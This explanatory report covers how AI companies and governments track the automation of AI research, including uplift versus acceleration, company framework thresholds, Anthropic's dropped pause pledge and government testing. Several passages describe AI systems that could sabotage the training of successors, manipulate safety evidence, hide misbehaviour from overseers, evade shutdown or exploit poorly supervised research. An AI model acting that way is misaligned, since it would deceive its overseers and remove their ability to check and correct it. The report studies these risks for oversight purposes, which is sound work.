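# Why governments and AI companies track the automation of AI research and development

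## What AI research automation means and why it is counted separately

AI research automation is the use of artificial intelligence to do parts of AI research and development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable models use them to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next generation. The idea that machines might improve machines dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". Everyday use of AI inside AI companies is recent, and between 2023 and 2026 companies and governments began to track AI research automation as a separate category, alongside capabilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

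Much of the tracking happens through company documents. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. A threshold is a stated level of capability or acceleration at which the framework requires a new safeguard or decision. Companies publish a model's test results in a system card and their overall judgement of the danger in a risk report.

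Definitions of AI research differ on whether to include work on safety and security. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that speeds up work on the capabilities of AI systems, including chip design. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security. The wider definition is more useful because it lets researchers compare the automation of safety work with that of other AI research.

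The most extreme form of AI research automation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term in a strict sense, to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

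### What AI can take over at each stage

For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed AI researchers about how they spend their time. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. According to the summary by Epoch AI, the research organisation for which Owen did the study, the researchers came up with hypotheses quickly and spent most of their effort on implementation. Chan and colleagues divide the loop into four stages, and AI has advanced unevenly across them.

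The loop starts with choosing ideas, such as a new training technique that might improve performance or a possible cause of an odd behaviour. Models can propose, filter and rank such ideas. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. A model saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another model, which knew how the session ended, judged whether the human or the AI had chosen better. It preferred the AI's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. The researcher's choice had room for improvement at these moments, but at 127 others where it was already strong, the judge preferred the AI's choice only about 20% of the time.

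AI does the most in designing experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. An employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by himself.

The next step is to run the experiment, which at large scale involves spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does this. Anthropic gives one example, in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days.

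Models analyze results by drawing charts and looking for patterns across runs. They also grade other models' outputs, a job that once needed human judgement and that companies now use AI to do on a very large scale.

One experiment combined all four stages. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap between a poor and an ideal supervisor they could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents did the research, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and a fixed question with a numerical score suited the agents unusually well. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

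Owen's interviewees expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas, and so far it has been. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each task's automation level from 0 to 5. At level 2, the AI assists while a human leads the work and reviews everything. At level 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a human supervises. Level 5 means little or no human involvement. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own work, labeling the levels AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic defines the top level more strictly, as having no human in the loop.

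### Tests, use, uplift and acceleration

A high automation level does not by itself mean faster progress. Public discussion often conflates what a model can do in tests, how much staff use it, how much more a researcher gets done with it, and how much faster AI advances as a result. An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates how much these can differ.

Larkfield's newest model solves 80% of a set of programming tasks that each take a skilled engineer four hours. That test result would be the same if nobody at Larkfield used the model, but the staff use it constantly, and it writes 90% of the company's new code. One researcher's 40-hour week used to contain 16 hours of coding and 24 hours of deciding what to try, reading results and talking to colleagues. With the model, the coding takes 4 hours, including checking. She can now do the same work in 28 hours, so her output has risen by a factor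 of 40/28, or about 1.4. This factor is called the uplift, and it measures how much AI raises the output of a researcher or team compared with working without it. Even if the coding took no time, her uplift would be only 40/24, or about 1.7, unless she found a way to replace some of the other work with more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

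Acceleration is the factor by which AI progress as a whole runs faster than in a stated earlier period. Larkfield tracks its progress with a capability index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Its best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 13, which is an acceleration of 1.3. Suppose one of the three extra points came from an unusually large purchase of chips. Only the other two are AI-attributable, meaning that they were caused by AI doing research and not by more computing power, staff or money, so the AI-attributable acceleration is 1.2. Larkfield could still accurately put 80%, 90%, 1.4 or 1.3 in a headline.

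Real measurements of AI use, code volume and productivity also diverge. In early 2025 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) later estimated that AI made developers from the same group 18% faster, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. It warned that the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that stood to benefit most may have dropped out of the experiment. Code volume is also a poor guide to productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Writing about the same figure, Thomas Kwa of METR defines uplift as the increase in a researcher's total effective output, of which code is one part.

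The gap between uplift and acceleration can be even larger. When METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the staff figure as very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because a faster individual does not make a company faster by the same factor. Researchers disagree about how much faster research labour must become to speed up progress by a given amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up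 research labour about fivefold would double the pace of progress; Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take a far larger speedup.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have produced that change by finding a better training method. To measure the effect of automation, a company or government has to subtract such causes first.

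### Why a separate category

Most entries on a list of dangerous capabilities describe a harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network. AI research automation affects how soon the other capabilities arrive, rather than describing a harm of its own. If research runs twice as fast, the model that can help with a weapon arrives sooner, and so does whatever comes after it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow.

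Faster AI research also changes the order in which developments arrive. Chan and colleagues note that automation could bring defensive tools forward too, which would be good if those tools came first. But faster research does not shorten the time workers need to retrain or legislatures need to understand a technology.

The potential size of the effect depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that trains AI, and the more capable systems that result find the next improvements sooner. A company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its computing power allows, around the clock and faster than people work. If each round of improvement speeds up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down, progress keeps accelerating without additional human effort. In the version Toner and colleagues describe, AI at first makes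 research perhaps 20% more productive, then ten times, then a hundred times, while human involvement falls towards zero.

The main reply is that labour is only one input to research. Ideas also have to be tested, and tests take up time on chips. A thousand automated researchers sharing a computing cluster sized for a hundred people would spend much of their time waiting to run tests. Progress could also be limited if AI masters coding but never learns to set a research programme, or if automating each task exposes a new one that only people can do. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and it expects that even under full recursive self-improvement, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI systems found ways to use it more efficiently.

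The two camps disagree about that last qualification. Those who expect an explosion think efficiency gains will stretch the available chips far enough to keep the loop going, while those who expect a plateau think the easy gains will run out. The Georgetown workshop concluded that evidence may not settle the matter in advance, since each side can explain away a contrary observation as temporary. There is a case for tracking automation even while the question remains open. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticized the company's argument for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. Limits on computing power affect how much research can accelerate, but even a doubling of its pace could be harmful.

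A second reason for the separate category is that the effect begins inside the company. A model that speeds up research does so from the first day the company uses it internally, often before any public release, whereas the danger from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice largely begins when the public gets access. Toner and colleagues found that internal use before release is common practice, and they describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret until the resulting systems start to operate in the outside world. A rule that requires tests at release would come too late in that scenario.

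The system card for Anthropic's released model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's assessment arrived at a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae reports. Outsiders who relied on the system card would have seen an earlier stage of the same trend.

### The oversight gap

The remaining reason is that people may lose track of the research they are supposed to direct. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs (the demand) and how much it gets. How much oversight a company can provide depends on its oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, working hours and monitoring tools it could use if it chose to.

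Suppose AI agents at Larkfield produce 1,000 changes a week that need human review. The staff have the time and knowledge to review 700, but with a launch approaching, they review only 500. That leaves 500 unreviewed. More reviewers or better tools would take care of the 300 that exceed capacity, but hiring would not fix the other 200, which went unreviewed because the company was in a hurry.

Automation can widen the gap by increasing the need for oversight and reducing people's ability to provide it. Agents work faster than people and produce more code and decisions, some with errors that are hard to spot. When models improve quickly, each decision to train the next one also carries higher stakes. Researchers who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge they would need to find mistakes in it. A company might also employ fewer researchers, which would leave decisions about dangerous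 systems to a handful of people. Toner and colleagues believe competition makes all of this worse, because companies will automate as fast as they can even where they dislike the effects. Several participants in their workshop raised the more speculative danger that an AI system with unwanted goals could use a poorly supervised research process to pursue them.

The same technology can also narrow the gap. AI agents leave extensive logs, including their intermediate reasoning, so a reviewer can reconstruct their work more fully than a human colleague's. They can be monitored continuously, which few employees would accept. AI can also do some of the checking. In a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Researchers who spend less time on routine coding could spend more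 on oversight or safety research, and the supervision experiment suggests that agents can speed up safety research too.

Chan and colleagues point out that a company may instead put the freed hours into building more capable models, which would raise the demand for oversight again. They also suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up than capabilities research. Progress in capabilities can be measured with a score, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look like a success.

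## How company safety frameworks made it a threshold

The first safety frameworks, published in 2023, had no separate threshold for automating AI research. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, acquire money or computing power and keep running without human help. In December, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, whose "model autonomy" category covered escaping from the company's servers, evading shutdown, gathering resources and doing AI research. A system can have some of these abilities without the others, since software can spread like a computer worm without being able to do research, and a very good automated researcher could speed up a company's work without ever leaving its servers.

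Google DeepMind was the first of the three companies to treat machine-learning research and development as a separate domain. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 listed it alongside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. A model would reach the lower of two levels if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading company, for example by tripling the pace at which algorithms improve. It would reach the higher level if it could automate the whole process of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

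Anthropic added its own threshold in October 2024, in the second version of its policy. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that models able to advance AI development could bring changes too fast and unpredictable for it to assess new risks in time. It adds that such models could also be an early sign that AI was about to automate research in other fields. The same update demoted self-replication to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no automatic safeguards. Anthropic admitted that it had chosen the 2023 threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were.

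In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) keeps the wording. A model reached "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Anthropic would rule out both levels if a model could not handle a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

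In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to make "AI self-improvement" one of three tracked categories, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. It moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to a separate list of topics for further research and stopped tracking persuasion. The revision gave AI research automation more prominence, but Zvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding important risks.

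### Where each company draws the line

OpenAI's category has two levels. A model reaches the first, High, if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that this level was not too high, because models below it would not be frightening in this respect. The second level, Critical, is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would accept as a sign of this an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. It would also accept an improvement as large as a model generation, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, if the company kept up that pace for several months.

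OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on new legal requirements. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model, Astra, appeared to be close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that rapid progress in the company's internal research had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent.

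Anthropic's version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has a single threshold that the company can meet in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, spends $40 million a year on researchers, AI agents that could do all their work for $200 million a year would meet the threshold.

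The second way is a doubling of the pace at which overall AI capabilities improve. Anthropic must observe or expect this doubling, and automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic defines a doubling as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. Its example starts from a year in which developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms, which multiplies effective computing by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of doubling the pace of progress, for the same reasons that uplift differs from acceleration.

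Google DeepMind has since replaced its tripling example. The September 2025 version of its framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. The acceleration level applies once the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

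The companies therefore compare the present with different pasts:

| Framework | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of progress in one year | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Double the pace, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further | Both the pace expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace observed without them over at least three model generations |
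| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | The equivalent of a capable engineer as assistant to every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025), by pace | Five times the pace, for several months | The time a comparable improvement took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | Substantially faster progress through the use of AI | Historical rates |

Suppose Larkfield's best score on its capability index rose by an average of 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 10 points in 2024. Its fastest sustained rise without much help from AI was 12 points a year, and Larkfield believes the score would still be rising at that rate without AI. With AI, it now rises by 20 points a year. This is 2.5 times the 2018 to 2024 average, which would satisfy Anthropic's February wording. Under the July wording, the ratio is 20/12, or about 1.7, so Larkfield stays below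 the threshold.

If the pace climbs to 26 points a year, the ratio becomes about 2.2. Larkfield would then cross Anthropic's threshold, provided that automation plausibly caused much of the increase and the trend suggests further increases. It would remain far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires five times the 2024 pace, or 50 points a year. Two companies with identical results could therefore report opposite answers while correctly applying their own rules.

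Anthropic has adjusted its baseline twice since February. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, when it meant a doubling of progress in capabilities. The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose Larkfield runs short of chips, and its progress without AI would fall from 12 points a year to 6. AI makes up the difference, so the score keeps rising by 12 points a year. That is twice the pace Larkfield would manage without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since AI might go on offsetting other causes of slowdown. It wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that a working definition has been difficult to write.

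The July baseline is better at isolating the effect of automation, but it has a drawback. If human researchers find a better training method and progress speeds up for three model generations, the threshold for AI rises too. Legislators and safety researchers would have less time to respond whether humans or AI found the method. A fixed period such as 2018 to 2024 is a better guide to how much faster the world has to adapt.

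### Replacing researchers or speeding up research

One practical advantage of a threshold based on replacing researchers is that a company can in principle test a single model before its staff start to use it. Anthropic's checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks worked this way, but it could rule out the higher levels only while models failed it. Once models passed, the company had to judge whether a model could really do a researcher's job. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling out that level was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the danger of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached that level.

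The thresholds also depend heavily on which researchers the AI is compared with. Anthropic's lower threshold of 2025 was about replacing one entry-level employee, while the version now in force is about replacing its entire research staff. OpenAI's High level requires only that AI give every researcher a good assistant, without replacing anyone. As METR pointed out in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, research could speed up a lot after AI becomes a good assistant but before it can replace the whole staff.

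A threshold based on pace can catch such partial automation, whether AI replaced one researcher or made a thousand of them faster, as long as the combined effect shows up in the results. But a benchmark score reflects research that the company finished months earlier, and by the time the score is available, staff may already be using a stronger model to build the next one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a November 2026 stock-market filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

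OpenAI's Critical level has the same problem more severely. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the level would allow about three years' worth of progress before the company had to act. At five times the pace of 2024, six months bring two and a half years of progress, and seven months bring almost three. The post also points out that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

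OpenAI could act sooner by judging that it already has an agent better than human research scientists, which weakens the complaint about delay. But the company would make that judgement itself, so the complaint about self-certification still applies. The post proposes instead that OpenAI halt when METR's "time horizon" reaches two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. This would be a clearer trigger, but it would still be a test result, and Larkfield's case illustrated how far test results can diverge from the speed of research.

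Anthropic addresses the delay with the words "observe or expect", so a company that expects acceleration does not have to wait for the benchmark scores. Anthropic relied on this wording when it declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026. One day earlier, it had written in the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the declaration is about the expected course of the company's research.

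Expectations are also harder to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Outsiders can recalculate a trend from published scores, but they need the data behind a forecast to check it. Getting an earlier warning probably justifies using a measure that is harder to check, as long as someone outside the company sees the forecast.

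### What a company has to do at the threshold

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the company had to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard when a model reached AI R&D-4. This standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop governments from stealing the weights.

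The affirmative case was arguably the more important requirement at the lower level. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that the threat at that level generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from the inside, and that it had little to do with theft.

Version 3.4 moves that danger to its own threshold, which applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage, for example, the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. A model can cross this threshold without being able to replace a single researcher. Only the high threshold remains for AI research automation, and Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

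At the high threshold, Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It plans ambitious research projects on security. It also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them, which it calls "eyes on everything". It would search for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the published principles for how Claude should behave. Anthropic also plans to test Claude's behaviour systematically, including by examining the model's internal workings and trying to provoke failures.

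One part of the plan is already complete. Anthropic wanted to become better at finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the corresponding roadmap goal in October 2026. It compared an automated system with the results of bounties it ran from April to September. The test concerned safeguards against biological weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic could notice an AI agent tampering with its research.

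The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not either. The developer should also show that its AI systems have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI may have done much of the safety research itself, so Anthropic advises developers to consider that AI systems might have manipulated the key evidence. The oversight gap is most awkward here because the people checking the research depend on the systems under review.

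Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete text and can publish disagreements, but not confidential details. Even below the threshold, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. This partly answers the concern that the effects of automated research begin long before a model's public release.

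OpenAI's framework requires stronger security controls at its High threshold. At Critical, it requires the company to halt further development until it has worked out safeguards for that level, which it has not yet done. Google DeepMind's framework calls for stronger protection against theft, with a higher standard for full automation, and for a safety review before the company uses such models internally on a large scale. So progress at three times the old pace could require Anthropic to carry out a monitoring plan and publish more, but OpenAI, the only company with an explicit halt requirement, would not yet have to stop.

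### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy used to include such a halt too. The original version implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2025 version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the commitment with the division between company plans and industry recommendations, regular risk reports, and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

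Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or shape laws, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes its assessment that this had worked only in part.

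Other companies' frameworks lend some support to this argument. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research automation. The August 2025 framework from Elon Musk's xAI covered malicious use and loss of control but also lacked one. Amazon did include one in 2025, for systems that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of advanced models. A developer without a threshold can still act on the risk, but it has not said in advance when it would.

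Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving models past the research-automation threshold. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

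These promises leave out an important case. Suppose Larkfield has adopted the same policy and develops such a model at about the same time as two rivals, one careful and one careless. It has no clear lead, and its competitors do not all have strong protections, so neither promise obliges it to wait. A pause by one company would achieve the least in this situation, if Anthropic's reasoning is right, but this is also when the public would have most reason to want somebody to stop. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the policy requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, to explicitly approve the risk report.

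Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning behind it. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier commitments and that abandoning them makes future coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break its word in practice. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong rejected the idea that the old pledge had always depended on what others did, arguing that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant that.

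Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks companies should treat these policies as works in progress, and he now considers the early strategy of specific commitments a mistake. His view has some merit, because the thresholds for AI research automation alone have changed repeatedly in two years. A company irrevocably bound to its 2024 wording would be following a rule that the people who wrote it no longer believe in.

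But Anthropic could have revised the definition to correct its baselines and still kept the pause attached to it. A second post by Zvi describes the result as a plan that the company can change at any time, which leaves outsiders to rely on trust. Much depends on what counts as a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of that. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are good enough.

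In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It had that freedom before it wrote any policy, and the old commitment was valuable to outsiders because it took some of that freedom away. In November its chief executive proposed that the law limit this freedom for every developer. His principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement.

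## How governments wrote it into tests, codes and laws

While companies were writing their thresholds, the British government was looking for ways to test for AI research automation. In 2023 it had set up the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, to study the risks of advanced AI. The institute paid for the interviews with AI researchers that Epoch AI published in 2024. It wanted to explore why researchers' predictions about automation differed and how they would test for the relevant capabilities, according to its *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*.

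In a survey that Owen cites, more than half of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, but individual answers ranged from years to centuries. To find out why predictions differed so much, Owen spoke to eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three worked or had recently worked at large AI companies, and the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. He asked about their work and their forecasts, then showed them two tests under development.

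Two of the eight participants expected that within five years, AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, and that these agents might automate half or more of the participants' current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect on research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

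Anthropic's supervision experiment suggests that by 2026 the two optimists were closer to the truth about what agents can do. The effect on productivity is less clear. METR's later estimate for open-source developers was 18%, just below the range that the participant thought extremely optimistic, though the estimate may be too low.

In the first of Owen's two tests, an AI agent has to replace a trained language model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that skips many of the comparisons. The agent then trains the altered model a little further and reports the model's performance. In the second test, the agent has to fix a fault in the timing of parallel operations that makes a program for Nvidia chips fail. Five of the eight thought that AI able to do tasks like the first would significantly speed up research, and six thought the same of tasks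 like the second. The sceptics replied that the tasks were too simple. The bug, for example, was clear and easy to reproduce, while research depends on harder, more open-ended problems.

The interviewees also explained how a model could do well on such tests without speeding up anyone's work. If its code is unreliable, a researcher has to check it, which can use up the time saved. One participant thought writing the code oneself was part of good research, because each small decision may matter when an experiment goes wrong. Five of the eight suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, instead of testing agents on their own. Owen concluded that agent tests might be most useful for detecting the extreme case where AI automates research rapidly and on a large scale.

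The eight interviews were useful mainly for showing the institute what a test of an agent would miss. They were too few to establish how common each view was among researchers.

### What the British institute measures

The UK AI Security Institute now tests models on simplified AI research tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems and covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's autonomy tests measure AI research and self-replication separately, as the companies have done since 2024, and also cover the more basic skills that lead up to dangerous capabilities.

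In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of these tests' software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%, and models have improved a great deal since. The success rate in the self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

The software tasks were "well-scoped", meaning that the agent was given a clear goal. The objection from Owen's sceptics applies here too, because a model can get much better at such tasks and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run.

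In other respects, the tests may understate what a model can do inside its own company. Developers can add software to a model that lets it use tools and break a problem into steps. The institute found that in late 2024, the best software of this kind raised the average success rate on a public programming benchmark by almost 40%. A company that has spent months adapting such software to its own code may get more out of a model than a government tester can in a few weeks. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the limits of what models can do.

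It has experience with the kind of study that five of Owen's interviewees wanted, but in biology. Non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. A similar study of AI researchers would need a company to lend its staff and unreleased models, and to make some of those staff work without AI for comparison.

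### The American memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024, President Biden ordered tests for a form of AI research automation. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) gave the American AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 180 days to test at least two advanced models before their public release. The institute was to examine whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts autonomously. It was also to test whether they could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

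The last phrase is narrower than AI research automation. "Such capabilities" refers to the dangers listed just before it, so the instruction covered a model that could build another model skilled at cyberattacks. It did not clearly cover a model that made a company's ordinary research twice as fast, although the institute could add other risks.

The tests depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The institute would share its findings with the developer and the president's national security adviser, and send the president a report at least once a year. The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyberattack risks to the National Security Agency (NSA) and for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy, but it gave no agency a comparable classified programme for automated AI development.

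That instruction ended on 5 June 2026, when President Trump rescinded the whole memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the old memorandum as outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns the test for automated AI development.

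The new memorandum is mainly about whether soldiers and intelligence officers can rely on the AI systems they use. It orders the NSA and other agencies to develop methods for testing these systems and requires that no supplier be able to switch one off without government approval. Its public text does not mention the automation of AI research, but a classified annex, which was due within 90 days, might. The memorandum also tells intelligence agencies to prioritise studying foreign AI technologies that threaten national security, which could include foreign companies' automation of research.

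The Council on Foreign Relations describes the change as bringing testing "in-house" and making assurance a term of government contracts. A contract gives the government more leverage than a voluntary test, but it covers only the product the government buys. An agency can check that a model obeys its commanders without learning what the model does in its developer's research department.

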